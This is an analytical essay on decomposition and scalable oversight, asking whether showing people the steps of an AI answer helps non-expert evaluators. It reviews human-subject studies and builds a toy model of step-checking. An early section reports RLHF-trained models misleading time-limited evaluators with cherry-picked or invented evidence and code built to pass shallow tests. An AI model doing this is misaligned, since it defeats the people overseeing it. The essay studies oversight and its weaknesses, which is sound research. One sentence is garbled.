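# Expertise-dependent benefit and decomposition as a scalable oversight strategy

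## What is decomposition meant to do for a human overseer?

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems at tasks where they may outperform their supervisors. Decomposition, one of its main strategies, splits a long or difficult AI answer, or the job of checking it, into smaller questions. Researchers hope that people can judge each of these questions and that the results combine into a sound judgment of the whole answer. But the benefit may be expertise-dependent, meaning that decomposition mostly helps people who could have judged the answer without it. If so, the supervisors who most need help would gain the least.

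Researchers have used "scalable oversight" to describe different problems. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, compare two definitions. Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016) wrote about training AI systems well with limited human oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, wrote about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. A method can reduce the attention that oversight requires without helping people supervise systems more capable than they are. Bodkin and colleagues also found no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

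### When the evaluator cannot tell good answers from bad

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train chat models. People rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model until the second rates its answers highly. This depends on the evaluator, the person or model that judges an AI answer. If evaluators can't tell a good answer from a bad one that looks good, training rewards answers that look good even when they are bad.

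*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could check a model's answers in limited time. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to check an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to check a program. RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their answers more often. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%. On the programming task it rose by 18 percentage points. Although nobody had trained the models to deceive, they cherry-picked or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the few simple tests an evaluator was likely to try. The models had only about seven billion parameters, so a model can mislead evaluators who are short of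 time without being cleverer than they are.

Stronger systems pose a more basic difficulty. At a talk in Toronto in November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked how a relatively unintelligent human can supervise a much more intelligent system. He compared it to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Hinton and his fellow speaker Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, called the technique a "temporary band-aid". Eight years earlier, Christiano had proposed a way past its limits that relies on decomposition.

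### Factored cognition and amplification

The factored cognition hypothesis is that people can solve hard problems by combining many small contributions from workers who know little or nothing about the larger problem. *Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a research non-profit that made the idea its main project, introduces it with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. You can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also get 15 minutes each but work so fast that you see their answers immediately. Each copy can in turn use 100 copies of its own, and so on. The question is which problems you still couldn't solve.

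Ought's example of a question too big for 15 minutes comes from a field of physics that the worker has never heard of. The copies don't know any physics either, but they add time, so the hypothesis holds only if enough short look-ups and small inferences, properly arranged, can substitute for a physicist's training. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary from a 2023 course on AI safety, mentions a possible counterexample from 1999, when Garry Kasparov won an online chess game against a large crowd of amateurs coordinated by strong players. This is weak evidence, since the crowd voted on moves and nobody restricted its members to small, isolated questions, but it is reasonable to worry that some skills can't be broken into small tasks.

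*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea into a training method called iterated amplification. A person takes a question and writes a useful subquestion, which a model answers. After several rounds, the person combines the subanswers into a final answer, and developers train the model to produce that final answer directly. At first the model's answers are random, so the person can answer only easy questions, without its help. Once the model learns to answer those, the person can use it on slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

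Suppose a chatbot states that the Eiffel Tower was the tallest structure in the world when it opened in 1889, held the record for about forty years, and lost it to the Empire State Building. It sounds right, and a hurried evaluator might well pass it. Split up, it gives three questions:

- Was the tower the world's tallest structure in 1889?
- Did it hold the record for about forty years?
- Did the Empire State Building take the record from it?

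The evaluator asks the model these questions and splits any that are still too hard. The question about the Empire State Building becomes a search for anything finished before 1931 that was taller than the tower. The search turns up the Chrysler Building, finished in 1930, so that part of the claim is false. Because the chatbot asserted all three parts, one false part makes the whole claim false. Developers then train the model to give this verdict without the intermediate questions. Once the model checks three-part claims reliably, the evaluator can use it to check a paragraph that contains ten of them, and later a chapter.

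The general argument is an induction. A question is level 0 if a person can judge answers to it unaided, and level *n* + 1 if it splits into questions of level *n* or lower. The first assumption is that people judge level 0 correctly. The second is that, for every question above level 0, they can tell which subquestions would settle it and what the subanswers jointly imply. Under these assumptions, their verdicts are correct at level 1, therefore at level 2, and so on, and no one ever has to grasp the whole.

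Both assumptions can fail. In the Eiffel Tower case, an evaluator might have asked only whether the Empire State Building is taller than the tower. It is, so the evaluator would have accepted the false claim even though every small verdict was correct. That mistake is easy to spot. But in a mathematical proof or a drug trial, the evaluator may lack the knowledge needed to tell which small questions would settle the large one.

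Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, make a related criticism in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that existing protocols assume one person can judge each subtask correctly, whereas experts disagree about some research subtasks. Combining the results of subtasks is also hard. Ten papers may each support the conclusion that a model is safe, but if they all share one mistaken assumption, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent findings. They still think decomposition is useful wherever the subtasks are easier to judge than the main task, but they consider it an open question how far that holds for alignment research.

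Evaluators also make plain errors, and these compound. Suppose an answer has 20 steps, an evaluator judges each correctly 95% of the time, the errors are independent, and a single one spoils the verdict. The verdict is then sound only about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their experiments, where accuracy fell slightly with each added level. But their method requires less than the induction is meant to guarantee. The person and several copies of the model together only have to do better than one copy alone, even by 10%, to provide a useful training signal. That claim is much easier to defend, but it doesn't establish that the verdict can be trusted.

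### Three uses of decomposition

Researchers apply the word to three arrangements that have less in common than it suggests.

One approach is to show a single person all the steps. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had a model split each question into subtasks, answer them and state its confidence in each answer. Participants saw the full list, supplied their own answers where the model's confidence fell below 0.8, and could override the rest. The model then combined the answers into a final one, so participants never did this themselves, although the inductive argument requires people to do it.

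Seeing the AI's draft answers can also make raters less accurate when the AI is wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried a similar method on 3,957 items. The accuracy of groups of three raters rose from 62.5% to 64.5% overall, but fell from 36% to 22% on the items the AI got wrong. The comparison was not randomized, but the result is consistent with raters mostly following the AI.

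Ought instead planned to give each step to a different person, who would see nothing of the rest. It later tried this on arguments about movie reviews. A judge who sees only one step can't defer to the AI's overall case, because they have never seen it. But a small question may make little sense out of context, and Xu and colleagues note that decomposition can fail in this way.

The remaining use of decomposition is to train a model on the judgments it produces, as amplification does. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a close relative, recursive reward modeling. To judge a novel, for example, a user gets help from agents that summarize the plot or check the grammar, which were already trained on the user's ratings of those narrower tasks. The scheme assumes that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. As more layers of helpers are added, the user does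 less and less of the evaluation.

Evidence about one arrangement doesn't necessarily carry over to another. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and the model learned almost as fast as it did from correct answers. But a hand-written algorithm did the decomposing, and they say the results don't show whether humans can decompose interesting real tasks. Training also discards the steps, so the finished model may reach its answers quite differently. Ought distinguishes supervising the steps of reasoning from supervising final results, and training a model only to reproduce the final answers is closer to the second. Conversely, a non-expert who gains nothing from a long list of AI-written steps might still do well with one carefully chosen question.

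### What "beyond human competence" can mean

A task may be too hard for a non-expert to check, as medical advice is for most people, even though any competent doctor could check it. It may take more time to check than one expert has, or it may be too hard for any expert to check.

The pressing problem at AI companies now is finding the time to review AI output. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of output to overwhelm reviewers long before experts become unable to understand it. Christiano and colleagues' phrase "beyond human scale" covers tasks such as securing a large computer network, where no single person can take in enough to judge an agent's behavior. That difficulty is at least partly due to the size of the task, so splitting up the work is an obvious remedy. It is less clear that splitting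 would help in the case Bowkis and colleagues raise, in which an AI system's argument for its own safety rests on concepts that no human can follow.

Individual evaluators show the same difference. An evaluator has an information gap if she could judge the answer but lacks the source text or the time to read it, like a doctor with no time for a 400-page trial record. A layman with the same record and a week to read it has a knowledge gap, because he lacks the knowledge or skill to assess it. Whole-task competence is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones without help. An evaluator with an information gap can use this competence once she has the text and enough time, but one with a knowledge gap doesn't have it.

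A step is the smallest unit of a decomposed answer that an evaluator has to judge. Step competence is the ability to tell sound steps from flawed ones, whether or not the evaluator could judge the whole answer. A layman may well catch an arithmetic slip in a trial report but have no idea whether the trial measured the right outcome.

### Testing oversight with people who know less

Nobody can grade how well people supervise a system that exceeds every expert, because nobody knows the correct answers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra suggested a way around this called sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues developed into an experimental design. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than the non-expert participants but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts, who only grade the result at the end. Researchers can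 also grade the result against known correct answers instead of using experts.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simple version in which participants questioned a chatbot, and assisted participants outscored both the chatbot and their own unaided attempts. The two tasks involved different gaps. On MMLU, a set of exam questions that are often about specialist subjects, participants mostly lacked knowledge. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question. Most educated adults could answer those questions after reading the story, so the experimenters created this information gap through the time limit.

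Sandwiching tests whether non-experts can supervise tasks that are beyond them. Bowman and colleagues describe the aim as a technique that people could keep using once systems outperform the best experts. Assuming that a technique tested this way would still work at that point is an extrapolation.

### The objection

The case against decomposition as an oversight strategy runs as follows.

1. Scalable oversight has to work for evaluators who lack whole-task competence, since ordinary feedback fails with them.
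2. Seeing the steps of an answer improves judgment mainly for evaluators who already have whole-task competence.
3. This is because judging the steps, and how they combine, takes much the same knowledge as judging the whole, so that evaluators without whole-task competence usually lack step competence as well.
4. Giving the steps to different people, or training a model on the resulting judgments, does not remove the problem.
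5. Specialists, AI critics and AI judges cannot supply the missing competence either.

Conclusion: decomposition does not provide reliable supervision in the cases that call for it.

Experiments can measure expertise-dependent benefit, the second premise, but finding it would not establish much by itself. Non-experts might gain little because they agree too readily with fluent AI-written steps, and a better interface could fix that. The objection needs the stronger claim that judging the steps takes the same knowledge as judging the whole. Amplification depends on that claim being false. In its account of the method, quoted in *AGISF Week 4*, OpenAI explicitly assumes that a person who can't judge a whole task can still take a piece of it and identify the smaller components.

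The premise that oversight must serve people without whole-task competence also addresses only gaps in knowledge. An overworked expert already has that competence but is short of time, so for her a decomposition that only saves reading time would be a success.

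## Who judges AI answers better when shown the steps?

According to the objection's second premise, seeing the steps of an AI answer should help evaluators who could already judge the answer more than those who couldn't. To test this, researchers would first measure whole-task competence by having people judge some answers without help. They would then show the steps to a random half of the people and only the final answers to the rest, and compare the gain among strong evaluators with the gain among weak ones.

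No published experiment appears to have both varied whether people see the steps of an answer and tested what they knew beforehand. Some experiments vary whether people see the steps but don't measure their prior knowledge. Others compare experts with laypeople but vary something other than the steps, or rely on self-reported expertise. This indirect evidence gives the premise little support, and the experiment closest to the right design, though small, suggests the opposite.

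### What the comparison should measure

A proper test gives four average scores, for strong and weak evaluators, with and without the steps. Expertise-dependent benefit is the difference between two gains:

(strong with steps − strong without) − (weak with steps − weak without)

Statisticians call the difference between strong and weak evaluators' gains from seeing the steps an interaction. If the steps raise strong evaluators' accuracy from 80% to 90% and weak evaluators' from 55% to 58%, the interaction is 7 percentage points, and the premise that strong evaluators benefit more holds for that task. If the interaction is zero, the steps help or harm both groups equally.

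An evaluator's accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI is right 70% of the time, someone who accepts every answer without reading it scores 70%, so a display that only makes people more likely to accept answers can raise their accuracy. A better score is discrimination, which is the rate at which an evaluator flags wrong answers minus the rate at which they flag right ones. Accepting everything or flagging everything gives zero, and perfect judgment gives 100 points.

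### Checking a claim in three parts

*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that most resembles decomposition as the objection describes it. The researchers asked 233 online workers whether ten claims were true and gave them Wikipedia passages to check against. One claim was that the General Agreement on Trade in Services is a treaty, that its purpose is to extend the multilateral trading system to services, and that all members of the World Trade Organization are parties to it. A language model had split each claim into three parts like these. A second model judged the parts, and the system combined its answers into a verdict on the whole claim. The researchers chose claims that had been split soundly and for which the AI's verdict was right seven times out of ten.

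All participants first made their own judgment, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their minds. In the control condition, they judged the claim as a whole and saw only the verdict. Some participants also saw the three parts and the AI's answer to each. Others had to judge the three parts themselves before they saw any of the AI's answers. The most demanding condition also asked participants to rate how useful each passage was, which was meant to make them read more carefully.

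| Condition | Accuracy | Rejected wrong verdicts | Rejected right verdicts | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's verdict only | 71% | 34.0% | 13.5% | 20.5 |
| Verdict and AI's steps | 67% | 24.4% | 14.3% | 10.1 |
| Judged the steps, then saw the AI's | 66% | 34.4% | 20.3% | 14.1 |
| Same, and rated the passages | 62% | 32.2% | 25.6% | 6.6 |

The last three columns are calculated from the accuracies that He and colleagues report for each claim. On average, showing the steps lowered accuracy by 4 to 9 points and discrimination by between a third and two thirds. Even the control group scored only 71%, barely better than the 70% that participants would have scored by copying the AI.

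He and colleagues say in their abstract that working through the steps can beat one-step collaboration when the AI's advice is misleading, but their table gives this little support. People who judged the steps themselves rejected 34.4% of the wrong verdicts, against 34.0% in the control condition. The claim does hold in comparison with people who saw the AI's steps without working through them, who rejected 24.4%. But there were only three wrong verdicts, and the effect of judging the steps varied among them. It raised accuracy from 9% to 26% for a false claim about a species of moth, but lowered it from 33% to 15% for a true claim about the company that ran the Orient Express, where the AI was wrong about two of the three parts.

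The average could still hide a benefit for competent evaluators. He and colleagues split the 117 people who had judged steps themselves into two halves by how many steps they got right. The better half reached 70% accuracy on the whole claims and the worse half 58%, which looks like what the premise predicts.

The difference between the two halves shows much less than it seems to. He et al. split the participants after the experiment, based on how they behaved during it rather than what they could do beforehand. People who read the passages carefully will tend to judge both the steps and the whole claim correctly, whether or not the steps helped them. The labels for the two halves, "high consideration" and "low consideration", also suggest effort more than skill. The control group wasn't split in the same way, so nobody knows how well equally careful people would have done without steps.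 The better half scored 70%, about the same as the whole control group, including its careless members. If people who judge steps well are also better than average at judging whole claims, the steps probably made them less accurate too.

The two halves also hardly differed in catching the AI's errors, which an overseer needs to do. When participants were right at first and the AI then gave a wrong verdict, both halves kept their answer a little over half the time (0.56 and 0.55 on He and colleagues' measure). But when participants were wrong at first and the AI was right, the better half switched to its verdict more often (0.59 against 0.41).

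He and colleagues asked participants beforehand to rate their expertise in fact-checking and in large language models, each with one question on a five-point scale. People who reported more fact-checking expertise were no more accurate (a correlation of −0.08, which could easily be chance). Those who reported more expertise in language models were slightly less accurate (−0.16) and trusted the AI more. Both correlations pool all four conditions, so they don't show whether the steps helped self-described experts more than others.

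### Does the layout of the steps matter?

Perhaps the participants would have gained more from steps that were easier to follow. Decomposition is supposed to make errors easier to find, and people tend to think it does. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested this with 50 participants and six layouts of the same model's answers to problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge. In the Least-to-Most layout, the model splits the problem into subquestions and answers them in order. In plain chain-of-thought, it writes out its reasoning as it goes.

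Lim and colleagues planted a single error in some of the answers. Participants located the error 90.5% of the time with Least-to-Most and 95.5% of the time with plain chain-of-thought. They raised false alarms on 20.8% of the answers without an error with Least-to-Most, compared with 7.7% with chain-of-thought. Yet 16 of the 50 participants named Least-to-Most as the best layout for critical evaluation, and only six named chain-of-thought.

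I wouldn't be a safe reading to conclude that explicit decomposition makes evaluators see errors that aren't there.

Each participant checked errors on just one problem, so each rate rests on fewer than 50 judgments. The percentages for located errors correspond to about 19 of 21 and 21 of 22, and the false-alarm percentages to about 5 of 24 and 2 of 26. The two layouts also carried different errors, because Lim and colleagues planted errors in the general-knowledge answers only for Least-to-Most and one other layout. Both layouts show steps, so this comparison is between two ways of showing them. Lim and colleagues asked participants about their technical background but did not analyse the results by expertise, so the study doesn't show who benefits.

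Better design can make steps easier to check, at least for people who know the subject. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 undergraduates solutions to grade-school math problems. Some read ordinary text. Others used an interactive display that colored the variables and let them move through the solution as text, pseudocode or a graph. Readers of ordinary text found the exact faulty step 66.1% of the time, compared with 79.3% to 85.2% for users of the interactive displays, depending on the format.

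These figures for locating errors are more useful than the headline figures for how often people correctly judged a solution right or wrong (73.5% with plain text and up to 85.6% with the graph). Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a participant who called all of them wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group. Zhou and colleagues also print the same test statistic for three different outcomes, so their significance tests are hard to rely on. Still, a gap of 13 to 19 points in locating errors is large. Every participant had taken a mathematics course beyond high school and could presumably have solved the problems unaided. The study is therefore consistent with the idea that competent evaluators benefit from well-presented steps, but it did not include a less competent group for comparison.

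The kind of task also matters. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues added written explanations to AI answers on logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT), and accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. People accepted more of the right answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones, up from 27.5%. On visual puzzles, explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, and in a related experiment with such puzzles, explanations only made people more confident. This is perhaps because people can check a verbal argument by reading it, but a verbal account of a visual pattern may be no easier to check than the pattern itself. Cohen and colleagues did not vary expertise either, but their results suggest that findings from one task may not generalize to others.

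### Comparing people who know more with people who know less

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the one this question needs. High school graduates were given hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. One group of 25 saw only the answers. Four other groups of 25 also saw, respectively, the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments on both sides. Before each answer, participants said how well they knew the problem. The table gives the percentage of answers they judged correctly.

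| Familiarity | Answer only | Full reasoning | Summary | Argument for | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know it | 80.0 | 63.6 | 79.2 | 76.9 | 61.5 |
| Might solve it with time | 47.4 | 61.7 | 51.8 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| Cannot solve it | 46.7 | 58.9 | 57.0 | 51.2 | 56.7 |

All four kinds of explanation helped people who said they did not know the problem, and none helped people who said they did. For the full reasoning, the interaction between the top and bottom rows is −28.6 points, the opposite of what the premise predicts. The self-ratings also seem to reflect actual knowledge, since people who said they knew a problem did far better with the answer alone than those who said they didn't.

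There are good reasons not to rely heavily on this result. Few participants knew any given problem, and the 63.6% figure could come from as few as eleven judgments, seven of them correct. Participants who said they knew a problem also had to write down their own answer before seeing the AI's. They could then compare the two, so an explanation could do little except lead them to change a correct judgment. The other participants started slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, so almost anything informative would have helped them. Participants also saw a reasoning trace rather than a decomposition into small questions, and they didn't have to judge each step separately.

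Palod and colleagues found that showing people the full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 75.0% and left their acceptance of wrong ones at about 54%, so the gap between the two grew from 6 points to 21. People who mostly could not solve the problems became somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though they still accepted more than half of the wrong ones. The paper's description of reasoning traces as persuasive but not informative is therefore too harsh.

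Comparisons between occupations give much smaller differences. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. Adding written reasoning to the AI's verdict raised accuracy by 2.3 points among tutors and 0.6 points among the online workers. But the tutors weren't better at the task to begin with. Without AI help they scored 69.6%, and the online workers scored 71.4%, so the experiment can't test a premise about whole-task competence. Both groups followed the AI's wrong verdicts more often when they could read its reasons.

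*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports a study of quality inspection in manufacturing, with professionals as the experts and online workers as the non-experts. Replacing an AI that gave no explanation with one that did raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on defective items and the accuracy on sound ones) by 7.7 points for experts and 6.3 for non-experts. The 1.4-point difference is smaller than the standard error of the non-experts' gain alone. This is respectable evidence that laypeople can use an explanation about as well as experts can when the evidence is in front of them. It is weaker evidence about decomposition, because pointing to a defect is a different kind of help from breaking an argument into steps.

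### When the evaluator knows something the AI doesn't

The premise seems plausible partly because a knowledgeable evaluator should be able to read the AI's reasoning and notice what it has missed. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) created almost exactly this situation in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*. Their 752 participants played hiring managers and decided which of 40 candidates to hire. For the first 20, participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more to the outcome than either of the other ratings. Participants knew that the AI never had this rating.

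The researchers designed the task so that people would be more accurate than the AI with the extra rating and less accurate without it. Participants first decided on their own, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. A random third of them saw the recommendation without reasoning, a third saw it with short reasoning and a third saw it with long reasoning.

In a large randomized experiment, participants with the extra rating agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning and 81.7% of the time when they saw the long reasoning, even though they had good grounds to overrule it. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 points without reasoning, 16.2 with the short version and 15.0 with the long one. This is a negative interaction, since the effect of showing the long reasoning was 3.2 points worse with the extra rating than without it.

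Chen, Gao and Liang's study is seriously limited as a counterexample to the premise, because the extra rating gave people information that anyone could use after a little practice, not the skill to find a flaw in a proof or a trial report. The study also leaves open how real experts would react. They might trust their own judgment more, or they might find reasoning written in their field's jargon especially convincing. But the result undermines the assumption that an evaluator who is well placed to correct the AI will use its reasoning to do so, since people gave the AI more credit when they saw its reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't cover personality fit.

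### How to read a difference between groups

Even a well-designed comparison of experts and non-experts is easy to misread. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) showed chest X-rays and a suggested diagnosis to radiologists and to doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Marking the relevant area on the image improved accuracy by 3.41 points for the radiologists (not statistically significant, *p* = 0.120) and by 5.66 points for the other doctors (significant, *p* = 0.042). These separate results don't establish that only the non-radiologists benefited, because they don't test whether the two groups' improvements differed.

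But Gaube and colleagues did not include an interaction in their model to test whether the two gains differ. The *p*-values imply standard errors of roughly 2.2 and 2.8 points. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, larger than the difference itself (2.25). The data are compatible with anything from a gain 9 points larger for the non-radiologists to one 5 points larger for the radiologists. The suggested diagnosis was also always correct, so the experiment can't distinguish doctors who understood the marking from doctors who became more willing to agree.

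Ceiling and floor effects can create or hide a difference in how much the steps help stronger and weaker evaluators. An evaluator who already gets 95% right can gain at most 5 percentage points, so on an easy task the weaker group will seem to benefit more. On a very hard task, weak evaluators may be unable to use the steps and only experts will gain, although a finer or clearer decomposition might have helped both. Time limits can have a similar effect. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (Ma, Koedinger and Wu, 2026) followed 36 graduate students who used an AI assistant for data analysis. Technical experience predicted success when students had plenty of time, but the gap may have disappeared when they were rushed. Oversight experiments often give people only minutes, so they could miss an advantage that would appear over days.

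Which group benefits more can even depend on how the gain is measured. Suppose the steps raise weak evaluators' accuracy from 50% to 60% and strong evaluators' from 80% to 88%. The weak group gained more in percentage points, 10 against 8. But the steps removed a fifth of the weak group's errors and two fifths of the strong group's, and they improved the weak group's odds of being correct by a factor of 1.5 and the strong group's by about 1.8. All of these descriptions are correct, but for oversight the most useful measure is usually how many wrong answers still get through. By that measure the weak group's 10-point gain helps little, because its evaluators still misjudge 40% of answers.

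Self-reported expertise is an unreliable measure and sometimes a misleading one. Ma and colleagues found that students' self-reported familiarity with language models did not predict success with the assistant. In the fact-checking experiment, people who claimed such expertise did slightly worse. Palod and colleagues asked whether people could solve the particular problem in front of them, which appears to work better, but a short test beforehand would be better still.

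Effort is the hardest thing to separate from skill. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports experiments with easy, medium and hard versions of a task. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong AI advice only on the hard version, where reading the explanation saved a lot of work. People seem to check when checking takes little effort compared with the alternative. An expert can read a technical step in seconds where a layperson needs minutes, so the expert may check more steps because each one takes less time. In He and colleagues' experiment, a correct judgment earned a bonus of five pence, which gave participants little financial reason to spend long checking.

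This matters for the objection because more pay or more time can make up for tedium, but not for missing knowledge. An experiment could separate tedium from missing knowledge by varying pay and time as well as whether people see the steps. It would need many participants because, with equal groups, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of the average effect of showing steps. If scores vary as much as they did in the fact-checking experiment, 240 people would give a good chance of detecting an interaction only if it were about 9 points or more. Detecting a 4-point interaction would take about 1,100 people.

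## Can someone judge the parts without being able to judge the whole?

The objection to decomposition depends on its third premise, that judging the steps of an answer takes much the same knowledge as judging the whole. If this is false, a non-expert could judge the steps well, and experts might still gain more from decomposition for reasons unrelated to their ability to judge whole answers. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how this could happen, though real evaluators don't follow its rules exactly.

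### A simple model of checking steps

Suppose an AI's answer has *n* steps. If the answer is right, every step is sound, and if it is wrong, exactly one step is flawed. An evaluator judges each step separately. She flags a flawed step with probability *h* (a hit) and a sound step with probability *f* (a false alarm), and her errors are independent. She rejects the answer if she flags any step.

She accepts a right answer only if she flags none of its *n* sound steps, which has probability (1 − f)^n. She accepts a wrong answer only if she flags none of its *n* − 1 sound steps and also misses the flaw, which has probability (1 − f)^(n−1) × (1 − h). Her discrimination is the difference between these probabilities:

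(1 − f)^n − (1 − f)^(n−1) × (1 − h) = (1 − f)^(n−1) × (h − f)

The factor (h − f) is her discrimination on a single step, and the other factor is her chance of getting through the remaining steps without a false alarm. The formula does not depend on whether she could have judged the answer without the steps.

On an answer with five steps, an evaluator who flags 90% of flawed steps and 5% of sound ones scores 0.95^4 × 0.85 = 0.69 out of 1. An evaluator who flags 50% of flawed steps and 40% of sound ones scores only 0.6^4 × 0.1 = 0.01. The second evaluator rejects 94% of wrong answers but also 92% of right ones, so her verdict barely helps to tell them apart.

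To see who gains, assume that an expert's discrimination without the steps is 50 points and a non-expert's is 10.

| Evaluator | Without steps (assumed) | With 5 steps | With 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, good at steps | 50 | 69 (+19) | 32 (−18) |
| Non-expert, good at steps | 10 | 69 (+59) | 32 (+22) |
| Expert, bad at steps | 50 | 1 (−49) | 0 (−50) |
| Non-expert, bad at steps | 10 | 1 (−9) | 0 (−10) |

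A non-expert who is good at judging steps reaches the same level as an expert who judges them equally well, and she gains more because she started lower. The losses in the table are probably too large, since a real expert who found the steps confusing could ignore them and trust her own judgment.

With 20 steps, even the good evaluator's score falls to 32 points. She still rejects 96% of wrong answers, but she now also rejects 64% of right ones, because she has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each sound step. She could partly fix this by flagging steps less readily. *Can we trust the judge?*, a forum post about oversight by debate, proposes modelling human judges with signal detection theory, which uses the same two rates. In the standard version of that theory, people can reduce their false alarms without becoming any more perceptive, but they then catch fewer flaws. If the good evaluator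 flagged only 1% of sound steps, she would still catch about 73% of flaws, and her score at 20 steps would rise from 32 to 59. The bad evaluator would gain much less. Even with five steps, she never scores above 4 points, however readily she flags.

Some of the harm from judging steps may therefore come from people flagging too many steps as wrong, rather than from a lack of knowledge. This would fit the fact-checking results from He and colleagues, where judging the steps mostly led people to reject more correct verdicts.

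The model so far covers only cases where the flaw is in one of the listed steps. The flaw may be elsewhere, as when an evaluator checks the Eiffel Tower claim by asking only whether the Empire State Building is taller. If the flaw shows up in a listed step with probability *v*, the formula must be multiplied by *v*, because otherwise the evaluator sees only sound steps and can't tell the answer from a right one. With *v* at 0.5, the good evaluator's 69 points fall to 35.

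Competence at the whole task can matter here because an expert may notice that a question is missing. An expert who notices half of the omissions and never sees one that isn't there scores 54 points, while a non-expert who judges the steps equally well but notices no omissions scores 35. The third premise is therefore more plausible for choosing the steps and seeing how they combine than for judging each step.

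### Two explanations for one pattern

Suppose researchers compare experts who are good at judging steps with laypeople who are bad at it. In the model, with five steps, the experts gain 19 points and the laypeople lose 9, an interaction of 28 points. The experts benefit only because they are good at judging steps, but the result could look like strong support for the claim that steps mainly help people who could already judge the answer.

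If the benefit of decomposition depends on people's ability to judge the individual steps, developers can write smaller steps, choose steps that need less background knowledge, or teach people to check them, and laypeople may catch up. This dependence would be unsurprising. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes scalable oversight as reducing harder problems to easier ones on which human judgment is reliable, and that already requires people to be good at the easier ones. But if the benefit depends on the ability to judge the whole task, better steps won't help people who lack that ability, and decomposition will fail where ordinary feedback already fails.

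In ordinary work, people can be good at judging the parts without being good at judging the whole, and vice versa. A paralegal may be excellent at checking whether a cited case supports what a legal brief claims, but have no idea whether the brief will persuade the court. A senior lawyer may sense at once that it won't, yet overlook a misquoted case.

Most measures of expertise mix competence at the whole task with competence at its steps. A radiologist is probably better than other doctors both at reading a whole X-ray and at judging a single marked area. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether they could solve each problem, which is close to measuring whole-task competence, but people who can solve a physics problem can usually check a line of algebra too. The split by correctly judged steps in the study by He and colleagues comes closer to measuring step competence.

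A better experiment would test the same people on judging whole answers without help and on judging single steps from other answers. Researchers could then see which score predicts how much people gain from seeing steps. They would have to recruit people like the paralegal and the senior lawyer, because if the two scores always rise together, no analysis can separate their effects. They would also need to use separate tests to sort people and to measure their gain, because someone who scores well without help partly through luck will tend to do worse the next time, which would look like a smaller gain.

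There is some evidence that help can benefit mainly weak judges, at least when the judge is an AI. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an extra turn of argument improved results more with a weakened AI judge than with the standard one.

### Does it help that the overseers are experts?

One reply to the objection is that experts, not laypeople, will supervise the most advanced systems. Cryptographers will check AI-written cryptography, and alignment researchers will check AI-written alignment research. They are experts facing tasks beyond their ability, so it may be fine if decomposition mainly helps experts.

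This reply is partly right. In the model, an expert who can't judge the whole answer at all but is good at checking steps goes from 0 points to 69, the largest gain possible with that level of step-checking skill. An expert in a field could well be able to check the steps of a task that is too large or too new for them to judge as a whole.

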